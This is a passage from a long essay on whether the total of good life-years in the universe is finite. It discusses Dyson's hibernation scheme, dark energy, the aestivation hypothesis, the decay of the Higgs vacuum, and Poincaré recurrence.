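If there are finitely many distinguishable histories, the best is only a finite number of steps above the worst. Someone could still insist that one good is infinitely better than another. Sandberg and Manheim answer that finite numbers can express the same preference. Suppose that A is infinitely better than B, B is infinitely better than C, and the universe has room for at most M of each. If C is worth 1, B is worth M + 1 and A is worth (M + 1)², a single A outweighs every possible combination of Bs and Cs. (Their own formula makes A worth M² + 1, which is slightly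 too little. If M is 10, one A is worth 101, but ten Bs and ten Cs are worth 120.)

This works only when the outcomes are certain. Some people might prefer any chance of A, however small, to a guaranteed B. No finite values can represent that preference, because a small enough probability always makes the gamble worth less than B. Sandberg and Manheim therefore also need a smallest meaningful probability. They argue that it would be absurd to bet on something so unlikely that no possible evidence could convince you it had happened, and that physics limits how much evidence there can be. This argument may not cover every case, since all observers could die, and nobody would be left to be convinced of it.

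### Value beyond our reach

An infinite universe may contain infinitely many good lives that nobody on Earth can affect. Sandberg and Manheim reply that only the difference a decision makes is relevant to it. If two policies lead to different events only within a finite region and for a finite time, we can subtract the value of one outcome from the other place by place. This gives a finite sum that does not depend on the order of counting, even if both totals are infinite. Comparing policies this way is better than counting only the life-years within reach, because every civilisation can keep the same goal.

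The reply assumes that only causal effects count. A commenter on *the upper limit of value*, Manheim's online post announcing the paper, objected that an infinite universe would contain infinitely many copies of each person. Under some decision theories, people should choose as if they were deciding for all their copies, because copies in identical situations choose alike. There would then be an infinite difference in value between eating a sandwich and not eating it.

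Manheim answered that the paper was about value that people can influence, but the decision theories differ on whether people influence what their copies do. The paper adds that people usually defend these theories by saying that they lead to better results, so using them to overturn the ordinary way of counting results would be perverse. This complaint is reasonable, but it does not show that the theories are false. *On infinite ethics* treats both causal and non-causal influence as ways we might affect infinitely many people.

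Causal influence could also be infinite. The physicist Lee Smolin has suggested that black holes produce new universes, and the commenter pointed out that making more black holes would then create infinitely many descendant universes. Manheim conceded that the paper perhaps should have discussed this.

The paper allows one exception. Random fluctuations in empty space might produce infinitely many conscious observers, known as Boltzmann brains. Sandberg and Manheim argue that nobody could affect what these observers experience, but accept that someone who cared about them would have a reason to destroy space itself or protect it. If anyone could do either, the difference between two policies would be infinite after all.

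### Finite but enormous

A finite limit can still be too large or too uncertain to guide a choice, as a rough estimate of good life-years shows. Krauss and Starkman assume that a person gives off about 200 watts, which at body temperature produces roughly 10^23 units of entropy per second. At that power, 7 × 10^67 joules would support about 10^58 life-years. If minds could run as software at the temperature of the horizon, producing the same entropy per second of experience, the same energy would support about 10^90 life-years. Isolated settlements might together use up to 64 times as much energy, but that is small compared with the factor of 10^32 between these estimates.

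Suppose policy A spends the energy on biological lives while the stars still shine, and policy B saves it all for software minds in the cold future. If B works, it produces 10^32 times as many good life-years as A, so it has the higher expected value unless its chance of working is below 10^-32. Nobody knows whether hardware could work at such low temperatures, whether the stored energy would last, or whether a year of software experience would count as a good life-year. The goal can therefore fail the stability test here too.

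Another commenter on Manheim's post pointed out a further problem with values that depend on M. If people discovered that the universe had room for more goods than they had thought, they would need to change their values to keep the same priorities. Manheim agreed that the formula was ad hoc. In reply to a similar objection, he also accepted that finding the actual limit would be important for anyone who took such preferences literally. The running example avoids this problem because it simply counts life-years.

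Sandberg and Manheim say that their argument depends less on the exact numbers than on those numbers being finite. They add that a finite maximum makes moral progress meaningful, because any finite achievement would be a zero fraction of an infinite maximum. Finiteness also guarantees that some policy is best if there are only finitely many distinguishable policies, but it doesn't help anyone choose between A and B.

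If there is a permanent horizon and the usable lifetime is finite, anyone can add only a finite number of good life-years. Both conditions are empirical. If all life had to end by some fixed date, the total would be finite even without a horizon, because a civilisation can reach only a finite region by any given date. If life ends only when its energy runs out, the horizon is also needed, because without it there might always be more energy to collect. Even with a horizon, the total would be infinite if a finite store of energy could support life forever.

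## Whether computation can go on forever

A finite store of energy could support life forever if each moment of experience used less energy than the one before and the amount fell fast enough. In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) worked out how this might happen in a universe that expands forever with no cosmological constant, a reasonable assumption at the time. He concluded that a society as complex as ours could live forever on less energy than the Sun gives off in a day.

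### The price of a moment

Dyson's first assumption was that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised, not on what it is made of. If so, life could move into colder bodies. Otherwise, life needs warmth and liquid water, and it ends when the fuel runs out.

Under Dyson's "biological scaling hypothesis", an otherwise exact copy of a creature with every energy a hundred times smaller, living in surroundings a hundred times colder, would have the same experiences a hundred times more slowly. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible, because smaller energies go with slower change, but nobody knows how to test it. The hypothesis is about copies built for the cold, so it doesn't imply that an existing creature would function normally if cooled.

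Experience, which Dyson called subjective time, therefore builds up at a rate proportional to temperature. The energy needed for each moment is also proportional to temperature, because each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy, Q, and getting rid of it at temperature T takes energy kQT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Power is energy per moment times moments per second, so it is proportional to T².

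For example, a person at 300 kelvin uses about 200 joules per moment, if a moment lasts a second. A copy at 3 kelvin would use 2 joules per moment, but each moment would last 100 seconds, so its power would be 0.02 watts instead of 200.

Waste heat prevents a society from getting ever colder. In deep space, a society can lose heat only by radiating it, and Dyson calculated that the maximum power a radiator with a fixed number of electrons can emit is proportional to the cube of its temperature. When the temperature falls tenfold, the society produces a hundredth as much heat but can radiate at most a thousandth as much, so below some temperature it can't radiate heat as fast as it produces it.

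Dyson put this minimum at 10^-12 kelvin times Q/N, where Q is now the entropy in bits that the whole society produces per moment and N is the number of electrons in its radiator. He estimated Q at 10^33 for humanity. If the radiator has as many electrons as the biosphere, about 10^42, the minimum is 10^-21 kelvin. A society at that temperature would run on less than 10^-34 watts, and one kilogram of matter, converted completely into energy, would power it for more than 10^43 years. But the energy needed per moment could not fall any further, so a finite store of energy would still last for only finitely many moments.

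### Why hibernation helps

Dyson's solution was for the society to sleep most of the time. It is awake for a fraction g of each cycle, while its radiator runs continuously at temperature T. Average heat production is then proportional to gT² and radiating capacity to T³, so T can fall without limit if g falls at least as fast. Sleeping reduces the energy needed for each waking moment only by allowing the temperature to keep falling.

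Suppose that T and g both fall in proportion to t^(−p), where t is the age of the universe. The totals over all future time are then

experience ∝ ∫ gT dt ∝ ∫ t^(−2p) dt

energy ∝ ∫ gT² dt ∝ ∫ t^(−3p) dt

The integral of t^(−s) out to infinity is finite if s > 1 and infinite otherwise. Experience is therefore infinite if p ≤ 1/2, and the energy is finite if p > 1/3. Any p with 1/3 < p ≤ 1/2 gives infinite experience on finite energy, provided the background radiation cools at least as fast as the society does. In a flat universe containing only matter, the radiation cools as t^(−2/3), which is fast enough.

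Dyson chose p = 3/8, so that total experience grows as the fourth root of time. He calculated that humanity would need about 6 × 10^30 joules for its endless future, which is a few hours of the Sun's output. Half of that energy would still be unused when the universe was 256 times its present age. Life would seem normal to those living it, but each doubling of total experience would take fifteen times as long as all the history before it.

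If good life-years are measured in experienced time, Dyson's schedule gives infinitely many of them using a small fraction of the energy a single star could supply.

### Clocks, energy levels and memory

The simplest and most damaging objection to Dyson's scheme is that, with a cosmological constant, the horizon's radiation keeps the background from cooling below about 10^-30 kelvin. The energy needed for each moment of computation then stops falling, so a finite energy supply runs out. Krauss and Starkman also argue that the scheme fails in any universe that expands forever.

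One of Krauss and Starkman's reasons is that a sleeping society needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy and has to shed heat, so it faces the same minimum temperature as the society. It will also break eventually, and nobody can repair it if everyone is asleep. If each sleep has a one-in-a-million chance of never ending, the society will wake about a million times on average, and its expected experience is finite. To have any chance of living forever, it would need clocks that improved so quickly that the chances of failure in all future sleeps had a finite sum. Krauss and Starkman doubt that a finite amount of matter can be made reliable without limit.

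Their more general argument starts from the gap between a finite object's lowest energy level and the next. Once the thermal energy of the surroundings is much smaller than this gap, the object settles into the lowest level and can no longer process information.

Krauss and Starkman also point out that finite matter provides finite memory. When its memory is full, a mind can learn something new only by erasing something old, which uses energy. It could avoid erasing by reversibly shuffling the same data forever, but only finitely many of its computations would be distinct, and they do not count this as life. The running example does not specify whether a good year that exactly repeats an earlier one counts again. If it does not, finite memory makes the total finite however much energy there is.

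Dyson had already worried about memory in 1979, when he wrote that immortality would hardly be worthwhile if people had to erase all trace of their origins. He suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which future astronomers could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. The capacity of such a memory grows only as the logarithm of time. With p = 3/8, experience grows much faster than memory, so people would forget an ever larger share of their past. Memory grows as fast as experience only at p = 1/2, the slowest schedule that still gives infinite experience.

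Dyson (2001) replied to Krauss and Starkman in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepting that they were right if life is digital but maintaining that analogue life could survive. His example was the Black Cloud, an intelligent cloud of dust from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. The cloud processes information through the movements of its grains and the forces between them, and it expands as it cools. The space available to each grain grows faster than its range of speeds shrinks, so the number of quantum states per grain rises as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. Each doubling in size therefore adds one and a half bits per grain, and the cloud has no fixed gap between energy levels for its temperature to fall below.

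Dyson's reply is a good answer to the argument about energy levels, but the important difference seems to be that the cloud grows, not that it is analogue. The gaps between levels shrink as a device gets bigger, so a digital memory whose parts kept expanding could also escape the argument. Krauss and Starkman found that a system could keep cooling only if its density fell as the universe expanded, as the cloud's does. But Dyson's reply does not solve the problem of broken alarm clocks.

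Noyes and Lindesay note in *Scientific Eschatology* that if there is a cosmological constant, an analogue memory must stop growing too, because the horizon's finite entropy limits the number of states of everything inside it. They suggest that a society might still run an engine forever by focusing the horizon's radiation on a boiler hotter than the horizon. But focusing thermal radiation cannot make anything hotter than the source, so the boiler would never get hot enough.

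### Dark energy that is not constant

The horizon's temperature is proportional to the expansion rate H, which stays constant only if dark energy does. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, therefore repeated Dyson's calculation for other kinds of dark energy. If w is constant and even slightly above −1, H and the horizon's temperature both fall in proportion to 1/t. This is faster than Dyson's schedule requires, so experience can be infinite even though the expansion accelerates.

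They also considered quintessence with a potential proportional to φ^n, where n is negative. The horizon's temperature then falls as t^(−q), with q = |n|/(4 + |n|). The society cannot cool faster than its surroundings, so p cannot exceed q. Since Dyson's schedule needs p to be more than 1/3, they concluded that life can last forever only if n is below −2.

This limit on n depends on their assumption that the waking fraction falls at the same rate as the temperature. A society could sleep more by making its waking fraction fall faster. If n is −1, for example, the temperature falls as t^(−1/5), and the waking fraction could fall as t^(−4/5). Total experience is then the integral of t^(−1), which is infinite, and total energy use is the integral of t^(−6/5), which is finite. A similar schedule exists for every negative n.

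| Universe | Background temperature in the long run | Infinite experience if T and g fall together? | If the society may sleep more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, matter only | Falls as t^(−2/3) | Yes | Yes |
| Constant w between −1 and −1/3 | Falls as t^(−1) | Yes | Yes |
| Quintessence, n = −4 | Falls as t^(−1/2) | Yes | Yes |
| Quintessence, n = −1 | Falls as t^(−1/5) | No | Yes |
| Cosmological constant | Constant | No | No |

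The table assumes Dyson's scaling hypothesis and perfect clocks. Freese and Kinney answer the argument about energy levels by saying that longer waves fit inside a growing horizon, so lower levels keep becoming available. They admit that this is speculative and that such a system may not be finite. It is also unclear how this would help a body of fixed size, because the gaps between its energy levels depend on its own size, not the horizon's. They accept that memory stays finite while the expansion accelerates, because no new matter can arrive. They add that quantum computers might greatly reduce the resources each thought needs. But reducing them by a constant factor cannot turn a finite total into an infinite one.

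If these results are right, the goal of maximising good life-years is very sensitive to w. If w is exactly −1, the total is finite. If w is −0.99, the total could be infinite, although the horizon's temperature would take about 1.2 trillion years to halve. If w is −1.01, expansion tears the universe apart in about the same time. Present measurements allow all three values.

### Energy from uneven expansion or collapse

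In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, Barrow and Hervik look for a source of energy that never runs out, instead of a way to make a fixed store last. If space expands slightly faster in some directions than in others, light travelling in the faster directions is stretched more and becomes colder. An engine can use the resulting temperature differences to do work. The energy ultimately comes from gravitational waves with very long wavelengths.

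In an open universe, where space is negatively curved like a saddle, this unevenness can persist forever. Barrow and Hervik show that the total information processed then grows without limit, either as a power of time or as the logarithm of time. This holds however small the unevenness is, and even if the engine's efficiency falls towards zero, as long as it does not fall too quickly.

Dark energy is the main problem for this proposal. A cosmological constant smooths out the unevenness exponentially fast, and Barrow and Hervik expect the same result for any lasting form of dark energy that accelerates the expansion. The proposal could work only if dark energy eventually faded and left a universe with slight negative curvature. Barrow and Hervik's calculation also covers a region that grows with the expansion, so the engine would have to keep growing too, and they do not explain how a finite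 amount of matter could form such an engine.

A collapsing universe poses the opposite difficulty, because time is short and temperatures rise. Dyson considered this case in 1979 and found it hopeless. If τ is the time left before the crunch, the background temperature rises as τ^(−2/3). A society at that temperature would have only finite experience, because the integral of τ^(−2/3) down to zero is finite, but it would need infinite energy, because the integral of τ^(−4/3) is infinite. Thinking faster could make the experience infinite, but would still take infinite energy.

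In *The Physics of Immortality*, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that the collapse of the universe could itself supply the energy for computation. The idea is similar to his earlier work with Barrow on energy from uneven expansion. If space shrinks at different rates in different directions, the temperature differences grow without limit as the crunch approaches. Computers could then run faster and faster, and complete infinitely many steps before time ended.

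Accelerating expansion has removed the main reason to expect such a collapse, although some models of dark energy still predict one. Even if a crunch is coming, Tipler's infinite total depends on unknown physics. Suppose the number of steps per second grows as 1/τ, where τ is the time left, which is just fast enough for an infinite total. Each tenfold reduction in τ then allows the same number of steps. Between one year and the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, τ shrinks tenfold only 51 times. The number of steps up to that point is finite, so infinitely many would have to happen within the last Planck time, when nobody knows whether general relativity, or even the idea of time, still applies.

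### When waiting always pays

In a universe that cools forever, computation takes less and less energy, which makes it hard to say when anyone should compute. Suppose a civilisation can store energy without loss, and its store would support a million good life-years today. Each time the background temperature halves, the same store can support twice as many. Waiting longer always yields more, so the goal fails the test of attainment for the same reason as the fund that doubles every century.

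The philosopher John Pollock described the same problem in 1983 with a bottle of "EverBetter Wine". The wine improves forever and its owner is immortal. Whenever the owner opens the bottle, waiting longer would have been better, but never opening it is the worst plan.

Unlike Pollock's bottle, energy can be used a little at a time. Our civilisation could use half its store now, a quarter after the temperature halves, an eighth after it halves again, and so on. Each portion would support half a million good life-years, so the total would be infinite. Dyson's schedule is a smoother version of this.

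No plan can have a larger total than infinity, so in one sense using energy gradually solves the problem. But a civilisation that wasted 99% of its energy and then followed the same plan would also get an infinite total. To say that wasting energy is worse, we need a finer comparison, such as which plan eventually gets ahead and stays ahead.

This comparison again leaves no best plan. Dyson's choice of p = 3/8 makes experience grow as t^0.25, and p = 0.35 makes it grow as t^0.3. To use the same total energy, a society with p = 0.35 must start awake only 40% as much as one with p = 3/8. It has less total experience until the universe is about 5 × 10^19 years old, and more from then on. A plan with p still closer to 1/3 eventually overtakes it, but p = 1/3 itself would take infinite energy.

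### Sleeping until the universe is colder

A minimum temperature rules this out, because waiting no longer saves energy once the background has reached it. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) uses the benefit of waiting to explain why we see no aliens. Its "aestivation hypothesis" is that advanced civilisations spread early, gathered resources and are now sleeping until the universe is colder. (To aestivate is to sleep through the summer.) With a cosmological constant, a joule will eventually be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. At that rate, the mass of the Earth could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

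Sandberg and colleagues are nearly right that the minimum temperature avoids the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". A civilisation's own activity warms it above the background, so using energy more slowly keeps it cooler. By their formula, halving the power gives about 19% more erasures in total, until the civilisation is almost as cold as the background. The total then approaches a ceiling without ever reaching it. No rate of energy use is therefore best, but this is harmless because a slow enough rate brings the total as close to the ceiling as desired.

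How much a civilisation can compute depends on how long it has. Sandberg and colleagues consider one that burns all the ordinary matter in a supercluster of galaxies. If it has to finish within 10^33 years because protons decay, it must run at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin. They give its total as 10^80 erasures, but the power and temperature they give imply about 10^90. If it can take 5.7 × 10^44 years, it can run at 10^-8 kelvin and make 10^93 erasures.

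| Plan | Erasures if protons decay after 10^33 years | Erasures if protons are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (10^33 years) | 10^90 | 10^90 |
| Slow (5.7 × 10^44 years) | 3 × 10^81 | 10^93 |

The slow plan has the higher expected total if the chance that protons are stable is above roughly one in a thousand. Few physicists would put the chance that low, so this decision is easier than many in this subject. An even colder plan, close to 10^-30 kelvin, would allow 10^115 erasures, but the heat from each would take about 10^17 years to radiate away.

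### Does computing now waste anything?

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that civilisations have no reason to sleep yet. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit would take less energy in a colder universe if the waste entropy had to go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of things that are not in equilibrium, such as hot stars near cold planets, and these can absorb the entropy instead. The resource a civilisation uses up is negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have. Erasing one bit takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

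For example, an ideal engine running between a hot block of matter and a cold one can power a computer and put the computer's waste entropy into the cold block. This can continue until both blocks are at the same temperature. Nothing has escaped to the background, so all the energy is still there for later use, and the civilisation has lost nothing by computing early.

Waiting becomes worthwhile only after the civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to a single temperature. The only difference left to exploit is then between that matter and the background. If the matter is at temperature T₁ and the background at T, the number of possible erasures is proportional to

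T₁/T − 1 − ln(T₁/T)

If the matter is twice as hot as the background, this is 0.31. If the civilisation waits until the background is a thousand times colder, it is about 1,990, or 6,500 times as much. A civilisation that spends its energy at once can't make up the difference by using each small further drop in temperature. A small drop ΔT allows a number of erasures proportional to (ΔT)², so the total gain approaches zero as the civilisation divides the cooling into ever smaller steps.

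Bennett and colleagues add that even then a civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as a new cold block while the rest of the universe cooled. This gives it a reason to control as much matter as possible, including matter with no other use. That counts against the aestivation hypothesis, which depends on advanced civilisations leaving the universe looking untouched. Sandberg and colleagues can reply that shining stars waste little, because a typical star loses less than 0.1% of its mass as light. But escaping light does lose negentropy, and a civilisation that could capture it would have no reason to sleep instead.

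The rebuttal means that someone maximising good life-years doesn't need to postpone every life until the universe is cold, because people can live now on temperature differences as long as they keep their waste heat. Once those differences are gone, the old problem returns. If the background then cools forever, the yield from the remaining heat grows in proportion to 1/T, so there is no best date to use it.

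A steady risk of losing the store would set a best time to use it even if the background had no minimum temperature. Suppose the background temperature falls in proportion to 1/t and the store has a constant chance λ of being destroyed each year. The expected yield is then proportional to t × e^(−λt), which is highest at t = 1/λ. If the risk is one in 10^17 per year, the best time to use the store is when the universe is 10^17 years old. A civilisation that mistakenly put the risk at one in 10^20 would wait a thousand times too long, and the chance that its store survived would be e^(−1000).

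## Vacuum decay and recurrence in an empty universe

If empty space were unstable, a store of energy would face a steady risk that nobody could guard against. Physicists use the word "vacuum" for the state that the fields filling space settle into when no particles are present. Our vacuum has less energy than any state close to it, but a very different state, on the far side of an energy barrier, may have less still. If so, our vacuum is metastable. Quantum tunnelling could take a small region through the barrier, and the new state would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The total of good life-years that someone was trying to maximise would therefore stop growing at a random date.

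### How a bubble forms

The physicist Sidney Coleman worked out the theory in 1977. When a bubble of the lower-energy state forms with radius R, its inside releases energy (4π/3)R³ε, where ε is the difference in energy density between the two states. Its wall requires energy 4πR²σ, where σ is the wall's energy per unit area. Small bubbles require more energy than they release, so they shrink and vanish. At R = 3σ/ε the two amounts are equal, so a bubble of this size can appear without any outside energy, and it then grows.

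Bednyakov, Fedoruk and Kazakov (2025), in *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM*, give the standard formula for how often this happens, per unit of volume and time:

γ = A e^(−B)

The number B depends on the easiest route through the barrier, which Coleman called the "bounce". To find it, physicists treat time as a fourth dimension of space and solve

φ″ + (3/r)φ′ = V′(φ)

where φ is the field, V is its potential and r is the distance from the bubble's centre. This is also the equation for a ball rolling over the potential turned upside down, with friction that fades over time. The bounce is the one path on which the ball starts near the lower-energy state and comes to rest exactly at today's vacuum. For a bubble with a thin wall, B is proportional to σ⁴/ε³, so doubling σ multiplies B by 16.

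In 1980 Coleman and Frank De Luccia added gravity to the theory and found that the inside of the bubble collapses if the new state has negative energy density. Boddy and Carroll (2013), in *Can the Higgs Boson Save Us From the Menace of the Boltzmann Brains?*, therefore treat space as ending at the bubble wall, so no new life could replace what the bubble destroyed.

### The Higgs field and the top quark

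The main reason to suspect that our vacuum could decay is the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their masses. When the field φ is large, its energy density is about λφ⁴/4, where λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. In the Standard Model, the theory of all the known particles, λ is positive at energies that experiments can reach, but the top quark, the heaviest of those particles, lowers it at higher energies. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) reports that λ becomes negative near 10^10 GeV, almost a million times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. (A gigaelectronvolt, or GeV, is roughly the energy in the mass of a hydrogen atom.)

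Once λ is negative, a large enough Higgs field has less energy than today's vacuum. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, found that λ falls to −0.0138 at about 3 × 10^17 GeV and then rises again. For this potential, B is 8π²/(3|λ|), or about 1,900, and e^(−B) is about 10^-826. With the other factors included, they put the rate at 10^-773 GeV⁴. If λ were 10% closer to zero, B would be about 2,110 and the rate would be about 10^92 times lower.

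The result also depends on how many layers of quantum corrections physicists include, with each layer improving the calculation. Bednyakov and colleagues calculated the chance that a bubble should already have reached us. The calculation with the fewest corrections implies that space should have decayed long ago. With one more layer the chance is about 10^-219, and with another it is 10^-574, give or take 152 powers of ten. They estimate that the missing corrections now add less uncertainty than the measured inputs do.

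The most important input is the mass of the top quark. Baer and Barger report that the vacuum is completely stable if this mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV, assuming that the Standard Model holds up to the Planck scale, about 10^19 GeV, where quantum gravity should matter. *The Standard Model from the LHC to future colliders* gave the same central value in 2015, when the measured mass was 173.34 GeV and stability looked less likely. Measurements have since moved closer to the boundary.

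| Determination | Top-quark mass (GeV) | Distance from 171.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Particle Data Group average | 172.1 ± 0.6 | 0.6 above |
| CMS, from rates of top-quark production | 170.5 ± 0.8 | 1.0 below |
| Ball, ter Hoeve and Stegeman | 172.81 ± 0.26 | 1.3 above |

CMS, one of the large experiments at the collider, estimated that allowing for the attraction between slow top quarks and their antiparticles would raise its value by about 1 GeV, which would put it almost exactly on the boundary. Only the last value in the table is clearly on the metastable side, by about 2.6 standard deviations. Bosse, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Constraining the real singlet extension of the SM*, start from a mass of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV and also conclude that nobody can yet rule out stability.

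Part of the difficulty is defining the top quark's mass. The stability calculation uses the "pole mass", the mass the quark would have if it were free. Quarks are never free, so the pole mass is ambiguous by roughly 0.2 GeV. Some measurements compare collisions with computer simulations, and physicists disagree by up to 0.9 GeV about how the mass in the simulations relates to the pole mass. A future electron–positron collider could avoid both problems by measuring a better-defined mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV.

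Even a perfect measurement would settle the question only if no undiscovered particles affected the vacuum's stability. Bosse and colleagues show that one extra field, interacting moderately with the Higgs field, could make the vacuum stable. Other new particles could make it decay faster. Andreassen and colleagues point out that unknown physics at very high energies could open new routes for decay, so there is no sensible way to calculate a minimum lifetime.

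### The chance of surviving at one place

A bubble can reach a given place by time t only if it formed inside that place's past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have arrived. Let V be the size of this region, measured as volume multiplied by time. The expected number of bubbles in it is γV. Bubbles form independently of each other, so the chance that none has arrived is

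S = e^(−γV)

If space did not expand, the past light cone would be a sphere growing at the speed of light as we looked further back. V would then be proportional to t⁴, and the danger per year would rise as t³.

A cosmological constant changes this. Once the expansion is exponential, the part of the past light cone that lies a time s before the present has radius

(c/H)(1 − e^(−Hs))

where H is the long-run expansion rate. However far back we look, the radius never exceeds c/H, the horizon's 17.3 billion light-years. Each additional year therefore adds at most one horizon-sized sphere to the region, and the danger per year tends to a constant:

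h = γ × (4π/3)(c/H)³

The chance that a place escapes vacuum decay for a long time T is about e^(−hT), where h is the decay rate. Because h does not change with time, a place that has survived for 10^100 years is as likely to survive the next year as it was to survive the first.

### Two meanings of "lifetime"

Andreassen and colleagues report that the universe has a lifetime of 10^161 years. In *Decay Rate of Electroweak Vacuum in the Standard Model and Beyond*, Chigusa, Moroi and Shoji (2018) report a decay rate of 10^-582 per billion years per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light-years). They convert this to 10^-580 per billion years for the horizon-sized region of the distant future, which implies an average wait of 10^589 years before decay. The two results seem to disagree by more than 400 powers of ten.

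Most of the gap comes from how Andreassen and colleagues define the lifetime, as the rate γ to the power −1/4, which has units of time. Converting both results to the same units gives the following.

| | Andreassen and colleagues | Chigusa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per billion years per cubic gigaparsec | 10^-609 | 10^-582 |
| Rate to the power −1/4 | 10^161 years | 10^155 years |
| Average wait at one place, 1/h | 10^615 years | 10^589 years |

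The rates differ by a factor of 10²⁷, which is well within the errors. In the calculation by Chigusa and colleagues, uncertainty about the top quark's mass alone could raise the rate by a factor of 10¹⁸⁴ or lower it by a factor of 10³²⁹.

If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the average wait is the right measure of how long a place will survive. The fourth root would be right if the past light cone could keep growing for 10^161 years, but the horizon stops its radius from growing after some tens of billions of years. For the lower limit, Andreassen and colleagues are 95% confident of more than 10^65 years by their definition, which is about when the smaller black holes evaporate. The same rate implies an average wait of about 10^228 years, long after the last black hole has gone.

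The fourth root is nearly right, however, if dark energy fades. In a flat universe containing only matter, V is about 0.17 c³t⁴, so the chance of survival falls to about a third after 1.6 times the fourth-root lifetime. V also grows as t⁴ if w is constant and between −1 and −1/3, because the horizon then grows in proportion to time. The same unstable vacuum would last about 10^615 years with a cosmological constant but only about 10^161 years if dark energy faded, because slower expansion lets bubbles arrive from farther away.

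### A discount set by physics

If a place produces v(t) good life-years per year for as long as it survives, the expected total with a cosmological constant is

∫ v(t) e^(−ht) dt

This is the formula for discounting at a rate h. Total utilitarians can accept this discounting, unlike the ordinary kind, because it gives every life full weight and adjusts only for the lower chance that later lives will be lived.

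| Good life-years per year | Expected total if the danger is constant | If the danger grows as t³ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, v | v/h | Finite |
| Grows as a power of time | Finite | Finite |
| Grows exponentially at rate g | Finite only if g is less than h | Finite |

Vacuum decay at any constant rate above zero makes the expected number of good life-years finite, because the limits on reachable matter rule out the lasting exponential growth that could otherwise make it infinite. For example, if the decay rate h is 10^-615 per year, ten billion good life-years a year would add up to an expected 10^625.

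With a cosmological constant, though, the discount has very little effect. The minimum temperature means that energy runs out anyway, and even if a civilisation took 10^200 years to use its supply, the chance of decay in that time would be 10^-415. The discount matters more if dark energy fades. Freeman Dyson's hibernation schedule, on which experience grows as the fourth root of time, could then go on forever if not for decay. A society that began at today's pace would have had about 3 × 10^48 years' worth of experience after 10^161 years, and decay would probably stop the total from growing soon afterwards.

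Even when the expected total v/h is finite, its size can be almost completely unknown, because it is inversely proportional to γ, and the 95% range that Andreassen and colleagues give for γ covers more than 5,000 powers of ten. If life could continue forever in the absence of decay, any chance that the vacuum is stable makes the average over the possibilities infinite.

### Could anyone trigger it?

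So far we have treated h as a constant of nature, but advanced technology might be able to start a bubble. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about this and received 20 replies. The respondents' average probability that the vacuum is metastable was 45.6%.

Few respondents gave an answer near that average as an actual estimate. Seven gave probabilities of 70% to 95%, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10% or less, and many of them doubted that the Standard Model applies at such high energies. The other six answered 50%, often to mean that nobody can know. The groups largely agree about what the Standard Model predicts but disagree about how far to trust it.

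The survey's 20 respondents then estimated how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven answered zero. Some argued that decay would already have happened naturally, either in the heat of the early universe or in some violent event since. Others thought it would take too much energy. Five answered between 90% and 100%, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything that physics allows. They suggested using artificial black holes and particle accelerators the size of the Sun.

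The paper reports a mean answer of 18.8%, which is inconsistent with the replies it describes. Five of the 20 answers were at least 90%, which alone would make the mean at least 22.5%. Two others, of 10% and 50%, raise that minimum to 25.5%. The sample is also weak because four in five of the physicists did not reply. Some said they feared that journalists would use the results to suggest that present experiments are dangerous, and Stone and colleagues suspect that this fear led some respondents to give lower answers. They do not claim that the results represent physicists in general.

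Natural collisions more energetic than those in present accelerators have not triggered vacuum decay, which is good evidence that the accelerators are safe. It is weaker evidence that no technology, however advanced, could trigger decay. A bubble needs a smooth, strong Higgs field throughout a small region, and colliding two particles is a poor way to produce such a field, however energetic they are. A civilisation that set out to produce one might do something that has never happened naturally. The early universe is a better test, but nobody knows how hot it became.

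Even a small artificial risk of vacuum decay would far exceed the natural one. If a civilisation produced ten billion good life-years a year but had a 10^-15 chance of triggering decay each year, its expected total would be 10^25 good life-years instead of 10^625. The danger would then depend on policy. A technology that increased the number of good life-years per year by half but doubled the yearly chance of triggering decay would reduce the expected total by a quarter.

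With a cosmological constant, distance offers some protection. A bubble cannot reach galaxies that have passed beyond its horizon, so once expansion has carried groups of galaxies so far apart that their settlers can never meet again, a bubble that starts in one group cannot destroy another. If a civilisation had settled a billion such groups, each with the same independent danger, the last would survive on average about 21 times as long as a typical one.

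### Recurrence

Suppose instead that the vacuum is completely stable and dark energy never changes. Once the last matter has decayed or drifted beyond the horizon, the region inside contains only the horizon's faint radiation.

In 2002 the physicists Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind argued that everything would happen again. Their argument relies on a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890. If an isolated system has a limited range of possible states and its laws never merge two states into one, it must eventually return arbitrarily close to its starting state. For example, if you cut a pack of 52 cards exactly in half and interleave the halves perfectly, keeping the top card on top, eight such shuffles restore the original order.

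The horizon's entropy is finite, so Dyson, Kleban and Susskind treated the region inside it as a sealed box with finitely many states. According to Boddy and Carroll, a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by ΔS happens about once every e^(ΔS) units of time, and the whole region returns to an earlier state after about e^S units, where S is the total entropy. With S at 3 × 10^122, this return takes about 10^(1.3 × 10^122) years. Changing the unit from years to seconds makes no practical difference at this scale.

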